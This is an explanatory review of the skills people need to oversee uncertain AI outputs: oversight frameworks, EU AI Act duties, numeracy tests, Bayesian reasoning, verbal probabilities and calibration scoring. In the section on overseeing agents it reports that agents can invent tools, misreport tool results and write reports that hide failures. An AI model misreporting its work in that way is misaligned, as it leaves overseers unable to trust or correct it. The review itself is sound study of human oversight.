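# The abilities people need to oversee uncertain AI outputs, and how they are measured

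## What a person overseeing uncertain AI output has to do

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system produces and steps in when something is wrong. It matters most where mistakes hurt people, as in medicine, hiring, education and the courts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts in such fields who used to do a task themselves now check a machine's attempt at it. An overseer is whoever is responsible for accepting, checking, overriding or escalating the system's outputs.

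Much of what an overseer receives is uncertain. For example, a radiologist may sign off head scan reports drafted by an AI system. A second program compares each draft with its scan, and it has marked one draft "80 percent likely to be faulty". The radiologist can release the report anyway, reread the scan, write a new report or pass the case to a colleague. The right choice depends on more than that number. The checking program may have a poor record with this kind of scan, or the radiologist may already have looked and seen nothing wrong. The consequences also matter, since missing a bleed does far more harm than spending ten minutes rereading the scan.

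### The forms uncertainty takes, and where it comes from

A numerical probability like that 80 percent is the easiest form to work with, because someone can later count how many of the drafts marked "80 percent" were faulty. A confidence score can look the same but mean less. Some scores only rank cases, so a draft scored 80 is more suspect than one scored 60, but nobody has established that 80 in 100 such drafts contain an error. Hedged wording ("this is probably an old calcification") gives no number, and two readers may take "probably" to mean quite different odds. Other systems return a set of candidate answers, such as three possible diagnoses, and a longer list indicates more uncertainty.

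Longer outputs are harder to read this way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that open-ended text and code often have no single correct answer to check against. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. It leaves behind a long record of plans, actions and intermediate results, and the doubtful points can lie anywhere in it, unmarked.

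Uncertainty also has different causes, and the sensible response depends on the cause. Some of it is chance variation. If two patients have identical scans but only one will bleed again within a week, studying the images for longer won't show which. Some of it is lack of knowledge. A bleed is either there or not, but the image may be blurred, or the AI's training may have included few scans from that make of scanner, and a second scan would help. A third cause is ambiguity. If a draft report says "no significant haemorrhage" and the scan shows a tiny old one, whether the draft is faulty depends on what "significant" means, and two competent radiologists can disagree about that even when they have all the facts.

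When uncertainty comes from chance variation, the overseer has to set a cut-off and accept some bad outcomes. When it comes from lack of knowledge, the overseer needs more evidence, and when it comes from ambiguity, the overseer has to decide on the standard. Ordering another scan, for example, won't settle a disagreement over wording. A single percentage, such as "80 percent", can combine all three kinds of uncertainty without showing which are present.

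### The basic measures

Suppose the system drafts 1,000 reports a month and 50 of them contain a real error. The base rate of faults, meaning how common they are before anyone looks at evidence about a particular report, is 5 percent. The checking program flags 36 of the 50 faulty reports, so its hit rate is 72 percent. It also flags 9 of the 950 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of just under 1 percent. That makes 45 flags, of which 36 are right, and 36 out of 45 is 80 percent. The label on the radiologist's screen is therefore accurate. (The 72 and the 80 are easy to confuse. One is the share of faulty reports that get a flag, the other the share of flagged reports that are faulty.)

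Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing turns out true. A useful estimate also needs discrimination, the separation of cases that turn out one way from cases that turn out the other. A program that marked all 1,000 reports "5 percent" would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the radiologist decide which reports to open first. A program could also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example by giving every faulty report 99 percent and every sound one 98 percent. Both measures apply equally to people's judgements.

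Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the best-known failure of appropriate reliance, has two forms. The radiologist might rewrite one of the 9 sound reports because the program flagged it, or release one of the 14 faulty reports because the program didn't flag it. Simple accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because a radiologist who always followed the program would judge 977 of the 1,000 reports correctly without adding anything to the program's own accuracy.

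### The steps of the job

The radiologist's decision breaks down into five steps, each of which draws on a different ability.

1. Read the expressed uncertainty. "80 percent likely to be faulty" is a claim about how often drafts with this mark contain an error. It is not a claim about how serious the error is, or about how many errors the program catches. This takes statistical reasoning, and in particular statistical numeracy: the ability to understand, compare and convert probabilities, proportions and frequencies.
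2. Judge whether to trust it. The figure may have been accurate last year, at another hospital, on another scanner. The overseer has to form a view of the program's calibration and discrimination on cases like the present one, often from thin feedback.
3. Judge one's own view. The radiologist has looked at the scan and thinks the draft is fine. How often is the radiologist right when feeling this sure? The ability here is calibration again, turned inward, and it belongs to metacognition, which is judging the quality of one's own knowledge and reasoning.
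4. Combine the two. If the program and the radiologist both relied on the same blurred image, their agreement adds little. If the radiologist also knows that the patient fell yesterday, that is separate evidence and should count separately. This step takes skill in weighing evidence.
5. Act, given what each error costs. A 5 percent chance of a missed bleed can justify rereading the scan, while a 5 percent chance of a misspelt heading can't. Here the overseer needs to turn a probability into a choice.

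A person may have to handle ambiguity at any point in this order, but ambiguity does the most damage when it comes up late. If nobody has agreed what "faulty" covers, the 80 percent has no definite meaning, and the later steps will be unclear too.

People can be good at one step and bad at another, as when an excellent diagnostician mistakes the 80 percent for the hit rate or a good statistician is unable to see the bleed. People also don't naturally take the steps in order. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They gave participants two exercises with 41 answers each and 20 minutes to check the grades, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to recheck every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that began with the AI's strengths and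 weaknesses, such as looking for points it had awarded unjustly, or about concentrating on borderline cases. Rechecking everything skips the second step and puts all the effort into the third. The workshops recorded what participants thought of each approach, which is weaker evidence than a count of the errors each approach caught.

### The framework of Gaube and colleagues

The five steps describe one person at a screen, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) considers that person as part of an organisation. Its framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judges its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

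The framework from Gaube and colleagues has two layers. The task layer contains the work itself, which in their example involves a tool that scores head scans for the probability of haemorrhage and the clinicians who use it. The oversight layer contains whoever monitors that work and can intervene in it, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses. These are roles, so one radiologist can both use the tool and oversee it. Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight by its purpose and reach. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs. Systemic oversight means monitoring aggregate behaviour, for instance for a slow decline in the model's accuracy, and may lead to retraining. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties.

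In every layer, the overseer repeatedly monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. The first four steps of the radiologist's job are part of monitoring and risk assessment, and the fifth is part of deciding. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening. This works only if the cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. To intervene successfully, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action has to exist.

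A bad outcome therefore doesn't by itself show a lack of ability. Numeracy won't help if the interface hides the confidence estimate, and good judgement won't help if the hospital allows no time for rereading. Most of the abilities in the five steps belong to interpretation, which is one condition among several. Sterz and colleagues had earlier made a similar point. In Faas and colleagues' summary, they say an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly.

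How much ability a person needs also depends on what the organisation wants from oversight. At the least demanding level in the framework, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person has to notice that an output is wrong. The most demanding level is synergy, which requires appropriate reliance and, at its best, lets the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

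Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring exercise revealed a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility, though both were formally in charge. So the template can reveal design flaws on paper, but these exercises didn't test whether organisations that use it catch more faulty outputs.

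### Overseeing agents

The radiologist has one output, one number and one decision to make. Overseeing an agent is much less simple. Mitchell and colleagues trace a progression from systems that give a single prediction or risk score, through chatbots that write open-ended text, to agents that produce a stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results. Agents generate this material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished and must keep approving actions for it to continue. People who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the literature calls approval fatigue.

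Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 61 percent chance of finishing without an error. Real errors are not independent, because an early mistake can corrupt everything after it, so catching early mistakes is important.

The agent's record of its work may be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite work showing that agents can invent tools, misreport what a tool returned, and write reports that hide failures. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as relying on the agent's plan to predict what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable when there is too much to read, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan.

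In the five steps, the overseer therefore often has no stated uncertainty to read. They have to decide where in the record a problem is likely to lie, and then judge evidence that the agent itself produced. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several agents interact, and that these systems may need guardrails before deployment. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

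### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns parts of this job into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, the company that supplies the system, must deliver it in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

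Neither article sets a test, a pass mark or a qualification. A deployer could hire a radiologist with twenty years' experience who has never seen a calibration record, and the wording would not settle whether that radiologist is competent to oversee the checking program. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find the duty on automation bias hard to enforce, and note that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly concludes that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit a requirement about what a person understands or stays aware of.

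These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a more general duty on providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

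Standards and official guidance may later provide more detail. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers providers' quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the requirements for such systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers, to separate guidelines still to come.

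## Statistical reasoning: reading probabilities and using base rates

The radiologist first read "80 percent likely to be faulty" as a claim about how often drafts with that mark contain an error. Psychologists have studied this kind of reading for decades, mostly using medical test results. The arithmetic is the same when the test is a program that checks another program's output.

### What statistical numeracy consists of

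Numeracy ranges from counting and telling the time to understanding fractions, percentages and probabilities. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) treats statistical numeracy as one source of risk literacy, the ability to interpret information about risk accurately and act on it.

Most of the comparisons and conversions an overseer needs are simple. If one supplier reports errors in 1 of every 200 summaries and another reports errors in 0.8 percent, the overseer has to convert 1 in 200 to 0.5 percent to see that the first supplier's rate is lower. If a supplier says an update halved the false-alarm rate, the rate could have fallen from 10 percent to 5 or from 0.2 percent to 0.1, and only the first drop would noticeably change anyone's workload. The hardest part tends to be working out what each percentage is a percentage of.

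Cokely and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people chose between simple lotteries and explained their thinking. People who scored high on numeracy restated the probabilities, compared sizes and took longer, though they didn't necessarily calculate more. This extra thinking fully accounted for their better choices. If the same holds for oversight, an overseer who has 15 seconds per item may lose much of the benefit of being numerate.

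### The Berlin Numeracy Test

Two older tests dominated this research, one with three questions and one with eleven. A typical question asks how many people out of 1,000 would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10 percent. Such questions are too easy for the people who usually oversee AI systems. In a British sample of physicians in training, the average score on the eleven-question test was 95 percent, and 64 percent got every question right, so the test can't rank those physicians against each other.

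Cokely and colleagues built the Berlin Numeracy Test to separate such people. They tried 28 candidate questions on 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former university students, and kept four. Two are about what to expect from repeated throws of an unusual die, and the other two require working out a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing given another.

Here is a new conditional probability question. A warehouse holds 600 parcels. Of these, 200 are going abroad, and 60 of those are fragile. The other 400 are staying in the country, and 90 of those are fragile. If someone picks a fragile parcel at random, what is the probability that it is going abroad?

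Of the 60 + 90 = 150 fragile parcels, 60 are going abroad, so the answer is 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. People may be tempted to answer 30 percent (60 out of 200), but that is the share of foreign parcels that are fragile, not the share of fragile parcels that are foreign. A radiologist who mistakes the checking program's 72 percent for its 80 percent makes the same error.

The computer version of the test is adaptive. It starts with a question that about half of educated people get right, then gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. After two or three questions, which take less than three minutes in total, it places the person in a quarter of the educated population. The test also has a paper version with all four questions, a multiple-choice version, and a one-question version that only splits people into a top and a bottom half.

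The paper reports 21 studies with 5,336 people in 15 countries. Participants in the Berlin sample also answered five questions about everyday risks, such as what a claim about toothpaste or cancer screening means, or how to read a weather forecast. People who scored in the top quarter on the adaptive version of the Berlin test got 84 percent of these questions right, compared with 68 percent for people in the bottom quarter. Scores on the risk questions had a correlation of 0.29 with the adaptive version, 0.34 with the paper version, and 0.20 with each of the older tests. The Berlin test therefore accounts for 8 to 12 percent of the differences between people on the risk questions, and each older test for 4 percent, based on the squared correlations.

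Cokely and colleagues tested whether the Berlin numeracy test predicts such things only because clever people do well on every test. They controlled for a test of fluid intelligence that uses abstract patterns, and for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of maths puzzles that measures how readily people jump to an answer. With the pattern test in the analysis, the Berlin test's coefficients were still 0.24 and 0.31. With the reflection test, they fell to 0.17 and 0.23, while those of the older tests fell below 0.10 and were no longer statistically significant. So the Berlin test measures something the other two don't, though most of the variation in how people understand risks remains unexplained. None of these studies had people oversee an AI system.

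Scores on the test also vary among professionals. Cokely and colleagues gave it to 51 physician assistant students in their last semester, who would soon diagnose and treat patients. About 16 percent scored in the bottom quarter and 16 percent in the top.

The test is a limited way to assess overseers. Its four questions can't show whether someone struggles with multiplication or with conditional probabilities. Its internal consistency was 0.59, below the usual target of 0.7, which is common for very short tests. Scores were very similar when people retook it five days later (a correlation of 0.91), but only about a dozen people did so. The quarter a person falls in also depends on the comparison group. At Tsinghua University in China, 75 percent of students reached the top quarter, while at the University of Granada in Spain, 48 percent fell in the bottom one. The paper prints the questions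 with their answers and calls for parallel versions that the same person can take repeatedly, which would be needed to track an overseer's skill over several years.

### Self-ratings and graph literacy

A quicker method is to ask people how numerate they are. On the Subjective Numeracy Scale, people rate how good they are with fractions and percentages and whether they prefer numbers or words. Their ratings correlate with objective scores, and the scale is less taxing to complete. But it measures confidence as well as skill, so an overseer who confidently mistakes a hit rate for the chance of a fault would probably rate themselves highly.

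Results from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a web panel of paid participants, show how much the choice of test can matter. One sample rated its own numeracy at 67 percent of the maximum. Another answered 70 percent of the questions correctly on the three-question test. When Cokely and colleagues gave the Berlin test to 1,612 people from the same panel, 49 percent scored in the bottom quarter. People who rate themselves fairly highly or do well on an easy test may still struggle with harder questions, such as those about conditional probabilities. The samples and scales differ, so these results don't prove that anyone overrated themselves.

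Graph literacy is the ability to get information out of charts. Researchers test it by asking people what graphs mean. It matters here because many AI systems display uncertainty visually. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had nurses and shift planners use a prototype that forecast how many staff a ward would need. Its chart showed a 95 percent prediction interval around each forecast, a band that should contain the true value 95 times out of 100. Participants often misread the band, and it made them less confident in their decisions.

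Both abilities apply mainly when there are numbers to read. In a survey of 632 German adults, *Do Risk Literate People Use Beneficial Heuristics Under Uncertainty?* (2026) found no link between numeracy or graph literacy and how well people said they used helpful rules of thumb in everyday life. The survey relied on self-reports, but it gives little reason to expect that a numerate overseer will do well with an agent's record that contains no probabilities.

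### Bayes' rule, worked through an error detector

Suppose an AI error detector checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1 percent are faulty. It catches 90 percent of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. If it flags an output, how likely is that output to be faulty?

The answer is the share of all flags that fall on faulty outputs. With P for probability and a vertical bar for "given", that is:

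P(faulty | flag) = P(faulty and flag) / P(flag)

An output is both faulty and flagged if it has a fault and the detector catches it, so the top of the fraction is P(faulty) × P(flag | faulty). Flags come from two places, faulty outputs and sound ones, so the bottom is the sum of both. Putting these in gives Bayes' rule:

P(faulty | flag) = P(faulty) × P(flag | faulty) / [P(faulty) × P(flag | faulty) + P(sound) × P(flag | sound)]

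With the detector's numbers, the probability is (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15 percent.

The same sum is easier with counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, which is again 15 percent. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of the sound outputs, but there are so many of them that the false flags outnumber the correct ones by more than five to one.

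The detector is still useful. A flag raises the chance of a fault from 1 percent to 15 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1 percent (10 in 9,415). An overseer who rereads only the 585 flagged outputs, about 6 percent of the total, will see 90 of the 100 faults.

The 80 percent on the radiologist's screen came from the same calculation, at a time when 5 percent of drafts were faulty. Suppose the drafting system improves so that only 1 percent are faulty, while the checker's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Out of 1,000 drafts, the checker would then flag about 7 faulty ones and 9 sound ones, so the correct label would be 43 percent. An overseer who understands base rates would expect the label to become outdated even though the checker hadn't changed, and would ask for a new figure.

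### How people get it wrong

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Most people who neglect the base rate when using the detector will say a flagged output is very probably faulty.

Researchers have worked out where such answers come from. In *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning*, Woike and colleagues modelled people's answers as the product of six rules, five wrong ones and Bayes' rule itself. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report that the data included more than 10,000 answers, and that an answer counted towards a rule only if it almost exactly matched what the rule would give. Applied to the detector, the rules give these answers:

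| What the person does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gives the hit rate | 90% |
| Subtracts the false-alarm rate from 100 percent | 95% |
| Subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate | 85% |
| Gives the base rate | 1% |
| Multiplies the base rate by the hit rate and stops | 0.9% |
| Uses Bayes' rule | 15% |

The six rules covered 64 percent of answers to problems stated in probabilities. The first three leave out the base rate, which makes a flag seem nearly conclusive. Someone who answers with the base rate makes the opposite mistake and ignores the flag. Training that tells everyone to "remember the base rate" would not help a person who already considers only the base rate.

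### How far natural frequencies help

The counts in the detector table are natural frequencies, the whole numbers someone would get by going through all 10,000 outputs one by one, so they preserve the base rate. "90 of every 100 faulty outputs and 5 of every 100 sound ones" is also a statement in frequencies, but these are not natural frequencies because they omit the fact that sound outputs are 99 times as common as faulty ones.

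In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) made the first case for natural frequencies. Earlier researchers had taken base-rate neglect as a sign that the mind has no procedure for Bayesian inference. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that nobody can tell whether the mind has such a procedure without specifying the format it works on. A calculator built for Arabic numerals, for example, fails on Roman ones even though it can do arithmetic. With natural frequencies, the problem takes only one addition and one division.

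Natural frequencies help people solve Bayesian problems, but less than their reputation suggests. McDowell and Jacobs pooled two decades of experiments, and an early version of their analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), covered 90 effects from 30 papers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports their final estimate that 4 percent of people solve such problems when given probabilities and 24 percent when given natural frequencies. According to Fenwick and colleagues, visual aids such as diagrams raised these figures to 26 and 47 percent.

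Some groups do better. Medical students got 7 percent of problems right with probabilities and 45 percent with natural frequencies in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Managers got 20 percent right with probabilities and 39 percent with natural frequencies in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*. Drawing the counts as a branching tree helps further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, participants gave 6 percent correct answers when they read probabilities in plain text and 60 percent when they saw a frequency tree. The median time per problem also fell from 4 minutes 36 seconds to just under 3 minutes.

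Even so, about three quarters of people in the meta-analysis failed with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many participants had turned the counts back into percentages and then struggled with the harder calculation. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that mainly the highly numerate ones benefited from natural frequencies. So a better display can't replace numeracy, and it may be least helpful to overseers with low numeracy, who need the most help.

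Researchers disagree about why the format works. Gigerenzer and others think the mind is tuned to counts because people have always met events one at a time. On the rival "nested sets" account, counts help because they make it obvious which group sits inside which, and anything else that does so should work equally well. Fenwick and colleagues describe a training study by Sirota and colleagues that favours the second view. Students were taught with diagrams, using either frequency wording or wording about chances, and both groups then solved 64 to 74 percent of problems, with no real difference between them. Both accounts support using a table like the one for the detector, so the dispute matters less for designing an oversight screen.

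Training also works, at least for a while. In a study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer that Fenwick and colleagues review, people scored near zero before training. Those taught to put numbers into Bayes' rule reached about 60 percent, and those taught to use natural frequencies reached 75 to 90 percent. Five weeks later, the first group had dropped to about 20 percent, while the second had kept its gains. But rule learners who expected a reward for remembering stayed at around 70 percent, and some of them had practised in the meantime. So people can learn the formula, but they soon forget it if they don't use it.

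Less evidence comes from AI systems. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when it expressed its uncertainty as a frequency. Most of the other experiments are word problems that supply the base rate. Real overseers often have to find the base rate first, for instance by checking a random sample of outputs. No display format will help if nobody has done this.

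### When a skewed AI meets base-rate neglect

An overseer without a reliable base rate may pick one up from the AI's own outputs. If those outputs are skewed, their sense of what is common could become skewed too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 46 members of the British public.

Participants read lists of symptoms and decided whether each fictitious patient had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers told them that the cold was the "most prevalent human disease", that influenza was common and that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each patient, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They did this 60 times with each of two AI models. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and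 the other on data in which about 90 percent of cases were dengue.

Before any advice, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants did not neglect dengue's base rate. That interpretation is generous, since someone who took "six cases in Europe" seriously would almost never choose dengue when the symptoms also fit a cold and influenza. Participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers do count as base-rate neglect.

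Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 21 percent, while advice from the skewed model raised them by about 58 percent. (The paper reports a doubling because it compares the skewed model's effect with the balanced model's.) The change over time is more worrying for oversight, because the skewed model seems to have altered people's first judgement, which is supposed to be the independent check. As people worked with the skewed model, they chose dengue more and more often even before they saw its advice, while with the balanced model they chose it less.

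Yet the same people didn't trust the skewed model much. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 12 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent with the balanced model. They may have discounted the skewed model's answers because they noticed it kept predicting dengue, but still come to believe that dengue was common.

The study was small, and its participants were laypeople judging synthetic cases. The researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, so it is exploratory. They chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time, far less often than a usable product would be. In the balanced condition, the three diseases came up equally often, so a participant who followed the stated base rates would often have been wrong. The researchers acknowledge that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or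 answer one has just seen, could explain part of the result. The experiment gives a good reason to look for the effect among real overseers, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

### What "likely" means to different readers

When a chatbot writes that a clause is "probably enforceable" or that a side effect is "rare", the reader has to supply the probability.

Readers assign very different probabilities to words such as "rare" and "common". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand such words. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7 to 21 percent between studies, and that of "common" from 34 to 71 percent. Individual readers differ even more than these averages do. Pooled across studies, "rare" meant about 10 percent. European drug labels use it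 for side effects that affect at most 1 person in 1,000, so a typical reader overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

People use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how language models put uncertainty into words. The survey also reports that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is frequent or its consequences are severe. "A bleed is possible" may therefore sound more probable than "a misspelling is possible", even when the same system is equally unsure of both.

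*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that interpretations of words like "likely" vary less within one person than between people, though some studies question even this. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50 percent, and another at least 75 percent. Two overseers on the same hospital ward could therefore handle the same hedged AI drafts differently for years without finding out why.

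Organisations have tried to standardise what probability words mean by giving them official definitions. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the definitions that American intelligence agencies use, in which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. They showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. Without guidance, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent on average. Putting the numbers in brackets after the words raised the overlap to 66 percent. A link to a table of definitions, or a note that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, made little difference. In an earlier study of climate reports, people opened such a table only one time in eight.

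AI models and people can also attach different probabilities to the same word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 language models gave for 11 expressions with pooled results from human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but mostly gave them higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people. So when a model uses "possible" for something it would put at 50 percent, many readers will think it is less likely than that.

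That experiment showed how models translate words on request. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, instead studied how models use them when answering questions. They compiled the values that people attach to 115 expressions and used these to score the hedges in answers from two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school maths problems, they did worse than chance, so an overseer would have done better to recheck answers at random than to start with the most heavily hedged ones.

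An overseer can avoid part of this problem by having the system put a number next to each hedge, since a number means the same thing to different readers. Most patients also seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples in which Andreadis and colleagues found data on preferences, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words.

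## Calibration: knowing how often one's own judgements are right

An overseer who reads the AI's number correctly still has to weigh it against their own opinion. Suppose the program has marked the draft "80 percent likely to be faulty", but the radiologist feels 90 percent sure it is fine. If the radiologist is right nine times out of ten when feeling this sure, there is a good case for releasing the report, but if they are right only six times out of ten, the program is the better guide. The radiologist can't tell which is true by introspection, because the feeling of certainty is the same in both cases, so they need a record of their past judgements.

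Overseers who are overconfident will tend to reject good advice, and those who are underconfident will tend to accept bad advice. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in 94 people who guessed from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 20 profiles, participants gave an answer and a confidence level, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final choice. People with worse-calibrated confidence more often made the wrong final choice, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). But these measures count every wrong final answer, so people who were just bad at guessing incomes would also do badly on them.

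### Scoring a set of judgements

Suppose the radiologist works through ten practice drafts, gives each a probability of being faulty, and then learns the truth:

| Stated probability of a fault | Drafts | Actually faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a faulty draft and 0 for a sound one. For N judgements:

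Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Each of the three faulty drafts marked 90 percent adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the sound one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the group adds 0.84. The drafts marked 10 percent also add 0.84, and the two marked 50 percent add 0.25 each. The total is 2.18, which divided by the ten drafts gives a Brier score of 0.218. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered "50 percent" every time would get 0.25.

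One number can't show whether the radiologist is badly calibrated or just can't see the faults. To separate the two, let w be the share of all judgements in a group, p the probability stated for that group, q the share of its drafts that were faulty, and ȳ the share of faulty drafts overall. Within one group, the average squared error is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Adding up the groups and rearranging gives:

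Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

These three terms are reliability, resolution and outcome uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration error, so a lower figure is better despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination, and it grows as the groups differ more in how many faults they contain. Outcome uncertainty depends only on how common faults are, so the radiologist can't affect it.

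In the example, reliability is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0 + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.018. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.25² + 0 + 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.050, and outcome uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.250. The score is therefore 0.018 − 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.218, as before. If the radiologist had said "75 percent" and "25 percent" instead of "90" and "10", the score would have been 0.200, and any further improvement would have required reading the scans better.

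Expected calibration error uses plain differences instead of squared ones:

Expected calibration error = Σ w × |p − q|

Here it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12, so the radiologist's probabilities are off by 12 percentage points on average. Many studies apply the same formula to people's confidence in their chosen answers and the share they got right.

Real judgements rarely fall into neat groups, so researchers usually sort them by confidence into bins, such as 0 to 20 percent. The result can change with where the bins begin and end. Rossellini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a Calibration Metric Be Both Testable and Actionable?* that expected calibration error is impossible to estimate from data in many practical cases.

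Two people can score equally well on calibration and resolution and still not be equally useful as overseers. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two perfectly calibrated judges with identical resolution. One says "0 percent" for a sixth of cases, "50 percent" for two thirds and "100 percent" for the remaining sixth. The other says "21 percent" for half the cases and "79 percent" for the other half. The first judge is more useful if the rule is to act on any chance above 25 percent, and the second is more useful if the cut-off is 50 percent.

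### Over-extremity and one-sided bias

Reliability measures how far a person's probabilities are off, but not in what way. The linear-in-log-odds model describes the error with two numbers. It converts each probability to odds, so that 90 percent becomes 9 to 1, and then takes the logarithm. This puts 50 percent at zero, with 90 and 10 percent equally far from it on either side. The model then assumes a straight line between the log-odds of the stated probability p and those of the real frequency q:

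log-odds(q) = α × log-odds(p) + β

In terms of odds, this means raising the stated odds to the power α and multiplying by e^β.

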